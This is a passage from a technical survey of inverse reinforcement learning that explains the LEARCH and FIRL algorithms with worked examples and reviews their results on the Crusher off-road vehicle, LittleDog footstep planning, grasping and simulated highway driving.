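LEARCH generalizes a method for weight vectors called exponentiated gradient descent, which Kivinen and Warmuth published in 1997. Ordinary gradient descent can be seen as a compromise. It approximates the objective near the current weights w_t by a straight line with slope g, then minimizes this approximation plus a penalty for moving far from w_t. With the squared distance as the penalty, the best choice is w_t − αg. The exponentiated version uses a different penalty, the unnormalized Kullback–Leibler divergence, and so minimizes

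g·w + (1/α) Σⱼ [wⱼ log(wⱼ/w_tⱼ) − wⱼ + w_tⱼ].

Setting the derivative with respect to wⱼ to zero gives gⱼ + (1/α) log(wⱼ/w_tⱼ) = 0, and therefore

wⱼ = w_tⱼ exp(−αgⱼ).

Each weight is multiplied by a factor and stays positive if it starts positive. LEARCH replaces the weights with the values of the cost function at different points in feature space. Ratliff and colleagues argue for this step by analogy because they considered a formal derivation too technical for their paper.

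Multiplication also makes a wide range of costs easy to reach. Ten upward steps of 0.5 multiply a cost by e⁵, or about 148, whereas ten additive steps would raise a cost of 1 only to 6. For weight vectors, exponentiated updates are known to cope well with many irrelevant features, because they quickly produce a few large weights and many small ones. Ratliff and colleagues think this pattern suits robot planning, where a few kinds of terrain should cost far more than the rest.

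### Theorem 3.1

Ratliff and colleagues show in Theorem 3.1 that a multiplicative step improves the objective when the program can follow the exact functional gradient. The analogy alone does not establish this.

Let c be a cost function that is positive everywhere, let g be the functional gradient of the objective at c, and let λ > 0 be a step size. The update replaces c by c·exp(−λg), which changes it by

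v(x) = c(x) (exp(−λg(x)) − 1).

The theorem states that if g is not the zero function, then

−∫ g(x) v(x) dx > 0.

To prove this, substitute v, which turns the integrand −g(x)v(x) into

c(x) · g(x) · (1 − exp(−λg(x))).

Where g(x) is positive, exp(−λg(x)) is below 1, so the last two factors are both positive. Where g(x) is negative, exp(−λg(x)) is above 1, so they are both negative. Their product is positive in either case, and c(x) is positive by assumption. The integrand is therefore positive wherever g is nonzero and zero elsewhere, so the integral is positive.

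For a small change v, the objective changes by about ∫ g(x)v(x) dx, which is negative by the theorem. A small enough step therefore lowers the objective wherever it is smooth, but at the kinks of the MMP objective, even a tiny step against a subgradient can raise it.

However, LEARCH, like MMPBoost, follows a fitted function instead of the exact gradient. In LEARCH this function is the regressor h_t, which only approximates the gradient's spikes. Ratliff and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not cover this approximation, and they leave to future work the question of when the algorithm performs well.

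The approximation can produce a step that increases the objective. Suppose the demonstration crosses one cell that costs 5, while the plan crosses two cells that each cost 1 and carry a loss of 1. Suppose also that the weak learners cannot distinguish these cells, so each learner outputs either +1 everywhere or −1 everywhere. Two of the labels are +1 and one is −1, so the best fit is +1, and the step multiplies every cost by e^α. The objective, the demonstration's cost minus the plan's loss-augmented cost, goes from 5 to 3e^α + 2, which is an increase for every step size α > 0.

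The fit gives every visit the same weight, although a change in log-cost has five times the effect on a cell that costs 5 as on a cell that costs 1. Multiplying each weight by the cell's current cost would solve the problem in this example, because the −1 label would then have a weight of 5 against a total of 2 for the opposing labels, and the fit would lower the costs. LEARCH does not include this factor, so Theorem 3.1 supports the multiplicative form of the update but does not guarantee that the algorithm converges.

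### The log-linear variant

In the simplest exponentiated version, the regressors are linear: h_t(x) = u_t·x. A sum of linear functions is linear, so however many rounds the program runs, the cost function is

c(x) = exp(w·x),  with w = Σ α_t u_t.

A weighted least-squares fit to D has an exact solution:

u = C⁻¹ Σᵢ Fᵢ(μᵢ* − μᵢ),  where C = Σᵢ Fᵢ diag(μᵢ + μᵢ*) Fᵢᵀ.

The sum to the right of C⁻¹ is the plans' feature sums minus the demonstrations'. Linear MMP moves its weights in the same direction, apart from its penalty on the length of the weight vector. The matrix diag(μᵢ + μᵢ*) in C has the two paths' combined visits on its diagonal, so C measures how large the features are on the visited cells and how strongly they vary together. Multiplying by C⁻¹, which statisticians call whitening, removes both effects.

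The road example has one indicator feature for road and one for grass, and the difference in feature sums in the first round is (−6, +4). C is the diagonal matrix with entries 6 and 4, so u = (−1, +1), which gives the steps in the table. Without C, the road's log-cost would have moved 1.5 times as far as the grass's because the road path was longer.

Whitening also makes the units of a feature irrelevant. Multiplying a feature by 10 multiplies its feature sums by 10 and its diagonal entry in C by 100, so its weight shrinks by a factor of 10 and the product of weight and feature stays the same. Linear MMP lacks this property because it penalizes long weight vectors, so a feature with large values can dominate the cost function through a small weight that incurs little penalty. If some features are redundant on the visited cells, C has no inverse, and a standard fix is to add a small constant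 to its diagonal.

The MMP objective is convex in the costs. It is therefore also convex in w when the costs are linear in w, but not when they are exp(w·x), so a local minimum of the variant's objective need not be global.

Ratliff and colleagues compared linear MMP with the log-linear variant on overhead images. In one test, the only features were blurred copies of a grayscale satellite image, and linear MMP failed on the held-out region much as it had in the MMPBoost experiment. The log-linear variant reproduced the expert's behavior there after six iterations. It also reached a substantially lower value of the training objective within 20 iterations than linear MMP did in 300.

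The other test used stronger features, including color classes, texture and several spectral bands. Log-linear LEARCH again had a clearly lower loss on held-out paths. Here the linear method also fitted linear regressors to the functional gradient, and kept costs positive by cutting them off at a minimum value. The main remaining difference was therefore the exponential, which supports the explanation that its wider range of costs led to the lower loss. However, both tests concern navigation from overhead images.

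An example with one feature shows why the range matters. Let x be 1 on road, 2 on grass and 3 in forest. A linear cost changes by equal amounts from one terrain to the next, so the cost of forest is twice the cost of grass minus the cost of road. As long as road has a positive cost, forest costs less than two cells of grass, so no such function can explain an expert who drives over three cells of grass to avoid one cell of forest. A log-linear cost changes by equal factors. With a factor of 4, the costs are 4, 16 and 64, and three cells of grass cost 48, which is less than one cell of forest.

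MMPBoost needed trees to succeed on blurred grayscale images. The log-linear result suggests that some of linear MMP's failure on those images came from its narrow range of costs, not from missing combinations of features.

However, exponentiation cannot supply a missing combination of features. It preserves order, so exp(w·x) ranks individual cells exactly as w·x does. The log-linear variant fails on the two-object example from the earlier sections, just as linear MMP did, because the plans and the demonstrations have equal feature sums. The formula for u then gives zero, and the weights never change.

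### Choosing a regressor and when to stop

Any regression software can supply the combination, including more flexible regressors such as small neural networks and regression trees. These can represent more complicated costs but are more likely to overfit, and Ratliff and colleagues recommend comparing several types of regressor on held-out example paths.

If every round adds a tree, the time to compute the cost of one cell grows in proportion to the number of rounds. This is tolerable for a satellite map, which the program converts to costs once, but not for a robot that must continually convert new sensor readings to costs while driving. Linear regressors avoid the problem because their sum is a single linear function.

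Ratliff and colleagues therefore describe a compromise that takes linear steps until the objective stops improving and then fits one small tree to the current data set D. As in MMPBoost, the tree's output becomes a new feature, and later linear steps can change its weight. Unlike MMPBoost, the method does not have to solve a complete MMP problem in every round. On overhead images, the compromise gave the best overall results of the four kinds of regressor they tried.

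In the two-object example, the linear steps stall immediately, so the program fits a tree of depth two that outputs −1 on the expert's cells and +1 on the others. In the next round, the linear fit gives this new feature a weight of 1 and the original features a weight of 0. After one step of 0.5, the expert's cells cost 0.61 and the others cost 1.65, or 0.65 with the loss subtracted. Both demonstrations now cost less than their alternatives by the required margin, and training ends.

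LEARCH leaves out MMP's penalty on the length of w and limits the complexity of the cost function by stopping early. If every regressor's output lies between −1 and 1, the absolute value of the log-cost after T rounds is at most the sum of the step sizes. With ten rounds and a step size of 0.5, the log-cost stays between −5 and 5, and the cost between about 0.007 and 148. More rounds allow more extreme costs and, with trees or neural networks, a more complicated cost function. Ratliff and colleagues cite earlier work on boosting which found that the number of rounds determines the effective complexity of the model. One can monitor the loss on held-out paths and stop when it begins to rise.

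Ratliff and colleagues also report that LEARCH tends to find better solutions than MMPBoost. The log-linear tests do not measure this, since both used linear MMP as the comparison.

### Demonstrations that no cost function can explain

Human demonstrations are often a few percent longer than necessary. A person may stay unusually far from an obstacle, or go left around it when going right would have been slightly shorter. If all the ground involved looks the same to the robot, no cost function can give the longer path the lowest cost.

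Suppose that a demonstration crosses 10 cells of uniform ground and the plan crosses 8. At any positive cost per cell, the demonstration costs a quarter more than the plan. D then contains ten −1 labels and eight +1 labels, all at the same feature vector, so the least-squares fit at that vector is (8 − 10)/18 = −1/9. The program lowers the log-cost by a ninth of the step size and plans again, but the new plan is also 8 cells long, so the next round gives the same fit. The two paths would cost the same only if the cost per cell were zero, which the exponential makes impossible, so the program keeps lowering the cost for as long as it runs.

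This can make the planner's path differ from other demonstrations. If the uniform ground is grass, the overlong path lowers the learned cost of grass, and the planner may then cut across grass that the expert went around in another demonstration.

The remedy is to give the two paths equal total weight. According to Ratliff and colleagues, it came from Silver, Bagnell and Stentz (2008), in *High Performance Outdoor Navigation from Overhead Data using Imitation Learning*. If U* and U_e are the visitation counts of the plan and the demonstration, the program replaces U* − U_e by

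U*/‖U*‖ − U_e/‖U_e‖.

In the 2008 version, ‖U‖ is the total number of visits (the L1 norm). On the uniform ground, the eight +1 labels then have a weight of 1/8 each and the ten −1 labels a weight of 1/10 each. The weights in each group sum to 1, so the best fit is zero and the cost does not change. In the road example, where the regressor can separate the two paths, it still outputs −1 and +1, so the correction has no effect.

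Ratliff and colleagues instead divide by the Euclidean length of the count vector (the L2 norm) and report similar results in practice. On uniform ground, the two paths' normalized counts cancel only if the program first adds up all visits to identical feature vectors. Each path then has a single count, 8 or 10, and dividing it by the norm gives 1. If every cell keeps its own entry, the difference is 8/√8 − 10/√10, or about −0.33, and the cost keeps falling. Measurements of real terrain are rarely identical from cell to cell, which favors the L1 form.

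The L2 form has a guarantee in return. If θ is the angle between the two count vectors, the inner product of the normalized and the original directions works out to

(‖U*‖ + ‖U_e‖)(1 − cos θ).

This is positive unless θ is zero, which means the two paths visit the same kinds of terrain in the same proportions. Otherwise, the corrected direction still lowers the objective to first order, if the program can follow it exactly.

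Silver and colleagues state the same result for the L1 form in their 2010 paper, but it does not hold in general. Suppose the demonstration crosses 20 cells of grass and 10 of road, while the plan crosses 7 of grass and 3 of road. The original direction is −13 for grass and −7 for road. The normalized direction is about +0.033 for grass (7/10 − 20/30) and −0.033 for road (3/10 − 10/30). The inner product of the two directions is about −0.2, so a small step in the normalized direction raises the objective. The conflict is slight and arises when the paths have similar proportions of terrain but very different lengths. Much of the original gradient then comes from the difference in length, which the normalization is meant to remove.

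Silver and colleagues illustrate the benefit of normalization with three training paths, one of which swings much too wide across grass. Without normalization, this path lowered the cost of grass so far that the planner could not reproduce one of the other two. With normalization, the cost of grass was about 12% higher and the planner could reproduce that other path. Normalization also improved results on held-out paths that people had drawn.

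### Corridors around the demonstration

Smaller errors need a different correction. If a person drawing a path brushes past some trees that they meant to avoid, LEARCH treats the path as correct and lowers the cost of trees. Normalization does not help because the drawn path and the planned path cross different terrain.

Ratliff and colleagues therefore treat the demonstration as the center of a corridor. In each round, the program finds the cheapest path that stays within a distance β of the demonstration under the current costs, and this path supplies the −1 labels. For one example, the objective becomes

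min over μ in the corridor of c·μ  −  min over all μ of (c − l)·μ.

The planner that finds μᵢ* can also find the path in the corridor if it may not enter cells farther than β from the demonstration. In an example from Silver and colleagues, two of the drawn paths ran slightly too close to trees. Replanning within a corridor moved the training paths away from the trees, and the learned cost of the trees was then three times as high on average. The planner could then reproduce a demonstration that it had previously failed to match.

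The objective is no longer convex, because its first term, which was linear, is now concave. The learned cost can therefore depend on where training starts. If the corridor contains one route along the trees and another through the open, and the starting costs favor the trees, the program labels the tree route −1, lowers its cost further, and may never try the other route. Ratliff and colleagues report that individual paths can lead to a poor cost function in this way, but that with more than a few examples all the local minima they encountered were satisfactory. They observed this in experiments but did not prove it.

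If the corridor width β is very large, the program can replace the demonstration with almost any path that already has a low cost under the current cost function, so the expert's choices no longer constrain the costs. Ratliff and colleagues choose β by its results on held-out paths. They also suggest varying the width along the path, so that an expert can require precision at a narrow gap and allow freedom elsewhere, or using several separate corridors when an expert considers two routes equally good.

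## LEARCH on robots: terrain, footsteps and grasps (2007–2011)

The largest test of LEARCH used Crusher, a six-wheeled off-road vehicle that can cross steep slopes, ditches, boulders and dense vegetation. DARPA, the US military's research agency, sponsored the work. *Learning for Autonomous Navigation* (Bagnell, Bradley and colleagues, 2010) describes the goal as driving safely and as fast as possible between waypoints 0.2 to 2 km apart.

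Crusher's onboard sensors gave detailed costs out to 20 m and coarser ones out to 60 m. This range was enough to steer around a rock but not to choose which side of a forest to pass, so the vehicle also carried a prior map made from satellite images and aerial laser scans. Its software merged the two sources into one cost map, and the Field D* planner searched this map for the lowest-cost route. Field D* is a variant of A* that allows paths to cross grid cells at any angle and replans quickly when new sensor data change the costs. Researchers first used LEARCH for the prior map and later for the onboard sensors.

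### Costs from satellite images

Before LEARCH, engineers made prior maps by training a classifier to sort the ground in the images into a few types of terrain, then choosing a cost for each type. According to Silver and colleagues, this took one or two days per test. With LEARCH, a person spent one or two hours drawing example paths on the satellite image instead. The same paths could train a cost function for any subset of the features, whereas engineers had to tune a new function for each subset. Ratliff and colleagues show that LEARCH also learned different cost maps from three sets of paths that expressed different preferences, one for the shortest way, one for keeping to roads and one for staying near trees.

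To score a cost map, the researchers planned routes between the endpoints of held-out drawn paths and measured how far each plan strayed from the drawn path. A plan's loss is the average of 1 − exp(−d²/σ²) over its cells, where d is a cell's distance from the drawn path and σ sets the distance scale. The loss is 0 if the plan follows the drawn path exactly and approaches 1 if the plan stays far from it.

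Ratliff and colleagues tried four kinds of regressor on this task: linear functions, neural networks, regression trees, and linear functions with an occasional tree added as a new feature. The fully nonlinear regressors often overfit, reproducing the training paths better than a linear function with a few trees but doing worse on held-out paths. The linear function with a few simple trees did well on both. Ratliff and colleagues remark that engineers had often designed costs of the same form by hand, mostly linear with a few special cases.

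They give no losses for the four regressors. Silver and colleagues later plotted a related result for Crusher's onboard sensors, with up to nine trees added to a linear function. The first trees lowered the validation loss and further ones raised it, but it stayed between roughly 0.57 and 0.61, so the trees improved a log-linear cost only slightly on this task. One likely reason is that the features, such as the height of the tallest object in a cell or the density of material at wheel level, already isolated much of what matters for driving.

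In the main comparison with hand engineering, the researchers trained a cost function on satellite imagery of a site of about 60 km² for which engineers had already made a cost map. A team member who had not been directly involved in making overhead cost maps drew the validation paths. The average loss was 0.551 with the learned map and 0.675 with the engineered one. If every cell of a plan were equally far from the drawn path, these losses would correspond to distances of 0.89σ and 1.06σ, so the learned map was better, but its plans still often differed from the person's. Silver and colleagues describe the learned map's loss as 23% lower, but these figures give a reduction of 18%. The engineered map's loss was 23% higher than the learned map's.

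This comparison tested new routes at a site for which both maps had been made. The usual practice was to draw new demonstration paths at each site, so the result gives little evidence about whether a cost function learned in one landscape works in another. In a small illustration of transfer, Silver and colleagues trained on a single path across an image of about 300 by 250 m and then planned three routes over terrain the learner had not seen. In the pictures, which are the only evidence, the routes cross similar kinds of ground to the demonstrated path.

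### Where the improvement came from

A smaller experiment, on a 2 km² site, compared LEARCH with manual tuning on both time and validation loss. An expert spent 40 minutes labeling terrain for the classifier and 20 minutes tuning the class costs, which produced a map with a validation loss of 0.56. Drawing example paths took 12 minutes, and the map that LEARCH learned from them had a loss of 0.43.

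Silver and colleagues then ran LEARCH on the same paths with only the classifier's five outputs as features, and the loss was 0.52. Choosing the class costs automatically had therefore reduced the loss by 0.04, and replacing the classes with the original features reduced it by another 0.09. Most of the improvement came from information that the classifier had discarded. For example, if a classifier merges two kinds of vegetation, no tuning of the class costs can give them different costs.

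Other experiments varied the number and quality of the demonstrations. Silver and colleagues first used a planner with a known cost function to generate optimal paths. As they added training paths, the learned costs improved on held-out paths, with diminishing returns because later paths partly repeated the constraints of earlier ones. Normalization corrects for overlong demonstrations, so, as expected, it made little difference with these optimal paths but clearly helped with paths drawn by people. Ratliff and colleagues report the same advantage in a plot of validation loss for up to 40 drawn paths.

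Narrow corridors around the demonstrations also improved the results on satellite data, but in tests of widths up to 15 cells, the advantage disappeared as the corridors widened. The pattern was similar on onboard sensor data, but the effect was tiny, with all losses between about 0.59 and 0.60.

### Driving with the learned maps

LEARCH became the default way to make Crusher's prior maps in 2007 and 2008. The vehicle used these maps for more than 600 km of sponsor-monitored autonomous driving at sites across the continental United States, and for hundreds of kilometers of other tests. This shows that the learned costs were good enough for routine use, but most of the driving did not test them against another map.

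The researchers directly compared learned and engineered maps in two tests, several months apart and at different sites. In each test, Crusher drove the same course with each map, and in the second it also drove without any prior map. The researchers scored each run by adding up the costs that Crusher's onboard perception software assigned to the ground it crossed. Engineers had tuned that software over several years, and it used much more detailed data than the satellite images.

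| Course | Prior map | Distance (km) | Average speed (m/s) | Total cost incurred | Highest cost at any point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Learned | 6.63 | 2.59 | 11,108 | 23.6 |
| 1 | Hand-engineered | 6.49 | 2.38 | 14,385 | 264.5 |
| 2 | Learned | 6.01 | 2.32 | 17,942 | 100.2 |
| 2 | Hand-engineered | 5.81 | 2.23 | 21,220 | 517.9 |
| 2 | None | 6.19 | 1.65 | 26,693 | 224.9 |

With the learned maps, Crusher drove 2–3% farther but incurred 23% less cost on the first course and 15% less on the second. It also drove faster, which suggests the ground was easier. On the second course, the engineered map achieved about five-eighths of the learned map's saving over driving with no map.

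However, each row of the table is a single run. By treating every stretch between two waypoints as an independent trial, Silver and colleagues found that the improvement in average cost was significant at the 5% level and the improvement in speed at the 10% level. Stretches of the same run are not fully independent, because they share the same weather, light and vehicle condition. Two courses also cannot represent the range of terrain Crusher might meet.

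The score measures agreement with a cost function that engineers wrote, not damage, failures or human interventions. If the onboard software misclassified tall grass as an obstacle, a route that avoided grass would look safer than it was. Field tests rely on such substitutes because nobody has a true cost function for a forest. Simulated benchmarks have a known true reward, and LEARCH later did less well on those.

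### Learning from what the robot could see

A satellite map is complete before the robot moves, whereas the onboard view changes all the time. Objects come into range, and their measured features change as the robot approaches. Silver, Bagnell and Stentz (2009), in *Perceptual Interpretation for Autonomous Navigation through Dynamic Imitation Learning*, extended the method to this setting, and their 2010 paper gives the algorithm:

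1. Record the raw sensor data while a person drives the vehicle by remote control.
2. Cut the drive into timesteps. At each one, run the perception software on the recording up to that moment, which recreates the map the robot would have had.
3. Treat the rest of the drive as the demonstration for that map.
4. Run LEARCH on all these maps together, counting visits only to cells the sensors have observed. The other cells get their cost from another source, such as the prior map or a constant.

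Because the recording holds raw data, engineers can later change the features and train again without asking anyone to drive.

Like the MMPBoost driving experiment, step 3 assumes that at each timestep the driver already intended the path they went on to take. This fails if, for example, the driver heads straight on, sees that the way is blocked and turns around. At the earlier timestep, the driver seems to prefer the detour for no reason. The program can detect many such cases by learning a cost function for that drive alone, using a more flexible regressor than the one it will use in the end. If a timestep's constraints are still violated far more than those of other timesteps, the driver probably changed plan. In one test, removing about 10% of the timesteps lowered the loss on the remaining ones and, slightly, on separate validation data.

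Silver and colleagues trained Crusher's final onboard cost functions on about 3 km of driving by three operators. Collecting the demonstrations took a few hours, spread over several months. Engineers had worked on the existing cost function for more than three years, and the version history records 145 structural changes and more than 300 parameter changes. Silver and colleagues estimate that this work took hundreds of hours. The comparison covers only the step from features to costs, because the learned functions used features from the same perception software.

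They also found that a cost function can depend heavily on the planner used to learn it. Field D* does not account for how tightly a vehicle can turn. On Crusher, a second, local planner chose among a small set of short maneuvers the vehicle could perform and used Field D* to estimate the rest of the route. Costs learned with Field D* alone were high enough to make a freely turning path avoid an obstacle, but too low to make the local planner steer around it.

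Learning with the local planner corrected this but introduced noise, because a single short maneuver often cannot reproduce what the driver did. The researchers therefore replaced the driver's path at each timestep with the best-scoring maneuver available, and used that as the example. They scored each maneuver by its average cost, using the costs learned with Field D*, plus a penalty that favored progress toward the goal.

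They compared three learned cost functions with the engineered one over more than 150 km. The vehicle drove about 37 km with each function, over 295 stretches between waypoints, so most of the ground was new to the learned functions. They could not use cost as the score because the cost function itself was being tested, so they recorded the vehicle's behavior instead. The numbers of safety stops below are the reported averages per stretch multiplied by 295.

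| Onboard cost function | Average commanded speed (m/s) | Direction switches per meter | Average motor current (A) | Safety stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-engineered | 3.24 | 0.107 | 7.53 | 8 |
| Learned with Field D* only | 3.34 | 0.081 | 7.11 | 16 |
| Learned with the local planner | 3.28 | 0.100 | 7.35 | 10 |
| Learned with the local planner, adjusted demonstrations | 3.39 | 0.082 | 7.02 | 9 |

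The function learned with Field D* alone made Crusher faster than the engineered function did, but it doubled the number of safety stops, a statistically significant increase. With the local planner and adjusted demonstrations, Crusher was also faster than with the engineered function, backed up less and drew less current, and all three differences were significant. Silver and colleagues conclude that it was about as safe, but the counts of safety stops, 8 and 9, are too small to establish this. A rough 95% interval for its true rate of stops runs from less than half the engineered function's rate to nearly three times that rate. The experiment does support the narrower conclusion that a few hours of driving gave performance close to that of a cost function that had taken years to tune, and somewhat better on several measures.

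Crusher's learned costs described only terrain, but drivers also have preferences about motion, such as avoiding sharp turns. Silver, Bagnell and Stentz (2012), in *Learning Autonomous Driving Styles and Maneuvers from Expert Demonstration*, extended the approach to these preferences. They report that it performed better than hand tuning and took less of the expert's time, both in simulation and on a real vehicle.

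### Footsteps

For a legged robot, the cost function has to score individual footholds. Ratliff and colleagues trained one for LittleDog, a small four-legged robot, on footsteps that a person had chosen by remote control. As in their 2007 experiments, the program compared 961 possible positions in a square ahead of the moving foot instead of planning a path.

Some features measured how far the leg would have to stretch from its old position and from the other three feet. Another measured stability as the radius of the largest circle that fits inside the triangle of supporting feet. Others described the ground below the foot, using averages of its height at several scales and curved surfaces fitted to it. The regressors were neural networks with one hidden layer of 15 nodes.

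In their 2007 footstep experiments, Ratliff and colleagues added to the cost directly and had to keep the loss between 0 and 1 for the learned costs to generalize. With the exponentiated version, they could use the squared distance between the chosen and demonstrated footholds as the loss, even though it has no upper limit.

Ratliff and colleagues present their results as pictures that show the predicted foothold beside the person's choice on held-out examples. In a sequence over rocky ground, the program tends to choose stable cracks, as the person did, and on flat ground its steps stay within the reach of the legs. The paper does not report the number of demonstrations or an average error, and it does not compare the learned cost with a hand-tuned one.

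Zucker, Ratliff and colleagues (2011), in *Optimization And Learning For Rough Terrain Legged Locomotion*, later described a complete system that took LittleDog over several types of rough terrain. It planned footholds and body motions with a hierarchy of fast algorithms. A simple method for learning cost functions from demonstrations replaced much of the careful work of engineering them. The system also replanned in real time and used reflexes and feedback control to recover from errors, so its success on the terrain does not reflect the learned costs alone.

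### Grasps

The grasping study had the smallest training set, 23 examples that a person demonstrated in simulation. The robot hand had three fingers and ten degrees of freedom, but for a given direction of approach, a simple controller reduced the choice to three numbers: how far to roll the wrist, how far to spread the fingers, and how far to back away after touching the object before closing them. Dividing each range into steps gave 2,496 possible settings.

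For each setting, the program measured the distance to the object along many rays from the fingertips and palm, and compressed these measurements into 15 features, which described only the shape of the surface near the hand. The regressors were neural networks with three hidden units. The loss compared fingertip positions instead of the three settings, because the hand is symmetric and very different settings can produce almost the same grasp.

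Ratliff and colleagues tested the method by leaving out each of the 23 examples in turn and training on the other 22. They show ten of the predictions beside the grasps the person chose and judge that the method typically generalized well, often placing the fingers so that they nearly enclosed the unseen object. They do not report an average loss or how many of the predicted grasps would have held.

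## FIRL and its successors: constructing reward features (2010–2017)

Crusher's engineers had given LEARCH features that already isolated much of what matters for driving. A designer who doesn't know what matters has to supply every measurement that might be relevant, and the learner must then select the relevant ones as well as combine them. Levine, Popović and Koltun (2010) built FIRL (feature construction for inverse reinforcement learning) for this case. It takes demonstrations and a large collection of primitive features, and produces a reward function and a new set of features. Each new feature is a logical conjunction, such as "in the right lane and at speed 4", which is 1 where all its conditions hold and 0 elsewhere.

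FIRL alternates between an optimization step and a fitting step. The optimization step assigns each state a reward so that the demonstrated actions are optimal, even if the current features cannot express those rewards. The fitting step then searches for conjunctions of features that can express them.

### A reward first, then the features

MMP and the MaxEnt model keep the features fixed and allow some disagreement with the demonstrations. FIRL's optimization step instead requires the reward to agree with the demonstrations, even if the current features can't fully express it, because the mismatch shows where the features are too coarse.

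At any point, FIRL's features divide the states into groups, with each state in exactly one group. Let r be the vector of rewards, one per state, and let Pr be the same vector after averaging within each group. A reward that the features can express is constant within each group, so r − Pr is the part they cannot express. The optimization step makes this part as small as possible:

minimize ‖r − Pr‖² over r and V, subject to

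- V(s) = r(s) + γ Σ T(s′|s, a) V(s′) for every demonstrated state s and action a,
- V(s) ≥ r(s) + γ Σ T(s′|s, a′) V(s′) + ε for every other action a′ in a demonstrated state,
- V(s) ≥ r(s) + γ Σ T(s′|s, a′) V(s′) for every action a′ in all other states.

Here V(s) is the value of state s, the sums run over the possible next states s′, and ε is a small positive margin. The first line requires the demonstrated action to achieve the value of its state, and the second requires every other action to be worse. Without the margin, a constant reward would satisfy all the constraints. The constraints are linear in r and V and the objective is a convex quadratic, so standard software can find the global minimum.

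The third line only sets a lower limit on V, so V may be too high in states the expert never visited. This is harmless if moves are deterministic and each demonstration runs to a terminal state. V is then exact along the demonstrated path and never too low elsewhere, so an alternative that appears worse is worse. With random moves, a demonstrated action can lead to an unvisited state whose value is too high, and the action may then appear optimal when it isn't.

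The fitting step grows a regression tree that predicts r from the primitive features, using all states as training data. At each node, it chooses the test that minimizes the variance of r within the branches. It stops splitting a branch when replacing the rewards there with their average still gives an optimal policy that agrees with the demonstrations. Each leaf becomes a new feature, defined by the conjunction of the test results on the path from the root.

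A new tree can refine the old features or merge them. If r varies within an old group in a way that affects the demonstrated choices, the tree splits the group. If two old groups now have similar rewards, the tree may drop the test that separated them and put their states in one leaf. Once the leaves can express a reward that satisfies all the constraints, the objective can reach zero.

On a new map, the agent measures the primitive features of each state, follows the tree to a leaf, looks up the reward, and then plans. Levine and colleagues point out that this works in any environment where the primitive features are well defined. The agent also gets a single deterministic policy, whereas Abbeel and Ng's algorithm can return a mixture of policies.

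### The two objects again

In the two-object example, a marks cells near object 1 and b marks cells near object 2. The expert prefers "both objects" to "object 2 only" and "neither" to "object 1 only". With a margin of 1 and single-step routes, the constraints are

r(both) ≥ r(object 2 only) + 1  and  r(neither) ≥ r(object 1 only) + 1.

FIRL starts with all four cells in one group. The optimization step keeps their rewards as close together as the constraints allow, which gives the two preferred cells +1/2 and the other two −1/2, up to a constant.

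| Cell | a | b | True reward | r from two demonstrations | r from three demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near neither object | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1/2 | 0 |
| Near object 2 only | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1/2 | 0 |
| Near object 1 only | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1/2 | −1 |
| Near both objects | 1 | 1 | +1 | +1/2 | +1 |

FIRL then builds the tree. Splitting on a or b alone brings no improvement, as with MMPBoost's classifier, but FIRL keeps splitting because averaging all four rewards would leave the agent indifferent, which would contradict the demonstrations.

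Suppose the algorithm splits on a first. It can then split the "a" branch on b and leave the "not a" branch unsplit. The leaves are "not a", with an average reward of 0, "a and not b", with −1/2, and "a and b", with +1/2. The last leaf is the conjunction ab, and the learned reward is exactly half the true one. But the two demonstrations equally permit splitting the "not a" branch on b and leaving the "a" branch unsplit. That tree has no feature for ab, and on a new map it would send the agent to a cell near neither object when a cell near both was available.

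The third demonstration from the MMPBoost section, in which the expert chooses "both" over "neither", adds the constraint r(both) ≥ r(neither) + 1. The optimization step now returns the true reward exactly, although the exact match is a coincidence of the numbers in this example. Splitting on b reduces the sum of squared deviations from 2 to 1, while splitting on a still leaves it at 2, so the tree splits on b first. Each branch contains two cells that a demonstration compares, so both are then split on a, giving four leaves, including ab with reward +1. These leaves can express the reward exactly, so the objective is zero and the run can end.

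The final tree has more leaves than it needs, because the two cells that lack feature a have the same reward but lie in different branches. The first split also shows a general weakness of greedy trees. With only two demonstrations, an irrelevant third feature would have looked exactly as useful as a or b.

### Highway driving among irrelevant features

Levine and colleagues tested FIRL on a simulated highway with two kinds of expert. The "lawful" expert drives fast but doesn't speed in the right lane, while the "outlaw" drives fast except near police cars. In both cases the reward for speed depends on a second feature, so a weighted sum of the primitive features cannot express either rule. Many of the primitive features were irrelevant to the reward.

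A supplement to *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* compares FIRL with three versions of MMPBoost. The standard version started with all the primitive features. MMPBoost has no mechanism for discarding features, so the other two versions used a crude form of selection in which linear MMP started with a single feature and the trees could add any of the others. MMPBoost (S) started with the indicator for speed 1, and MMPBoost (L) with the indicator for the middle lane. All three versions used trees of depth 5. The standard version ran for 8 rounds and the other two for 16.

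In the table, misprediction is the percentage of the expert's actions that the learned policy got wrong. Feature distance measures how far apart the two policies' expected feature counts are. The first number in each cell is for the lawful task and the second for the outlaw task.

| Policy | Misprediction (%) | Feature distance | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 2.410 / 2.375 |
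| FIRL | 22.9 / 24.2 | 0.025 / 0.027 | 2.314 / 2.376 |
| MMPBoost (S) | 24.1 / 24.8 | 0.088 / 0.073 | 2.410 / 2.538 |
| MMPBoost (L) | 25.6 / 25.6 | 0.086 / 0.067 | 1.503 / 1.795 |
| MMPBoost | 27.2 / 26.7 | 0.113 / 0.090 | 1.068 / 1.056 |
| Linear MMP | 27.0 / 27.2 | 0.111 / 0.096 | 1.068 / 1.056 |
| Abbeel and Ng | 38.6 / 39.3 | 0.202 / 0.164 | 1.054 / 1.055 |
| Random | 42.7 / 41.4 | 0.220 / 0.184 | 1.053 / 1.051 |

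Boosting made almost no difference here. Standard MMPBoost had the same average speed as linear MMP in both tasks. In videos of the learned policies on a stretch of highway not used in training, MMPBoost drove a short distance and then slowed to speed 1. FIRL kept close to the expert's speed, and its feature distance was less than a quarter of MMPBoost's on the lawful task and less than a third on the outlaw task.

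The misprediction rates are much closer together, and FIRL still got more than a fifth of the actions wrong. The misprediction rate is also a poor guide to whether a policy follows the rule. On the outlaw task, MMPBoost (S) was within a percentage point of FIRL's rate but frequently sped near police cars. On the lawful task, it matched the expert's average speed exactly but sometimes sped in the right lane.

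Levine and colleagues chose the starting feature for MMPBoost (S) because they knew that speed mattered and that the other algorithms tended to slow down when they shouldn't. When it started with the middle-lane indicator instead, its average speed on the lawful task fell from 2.41 to 1.50, so withholding features works only if someone already knows which one to keep.

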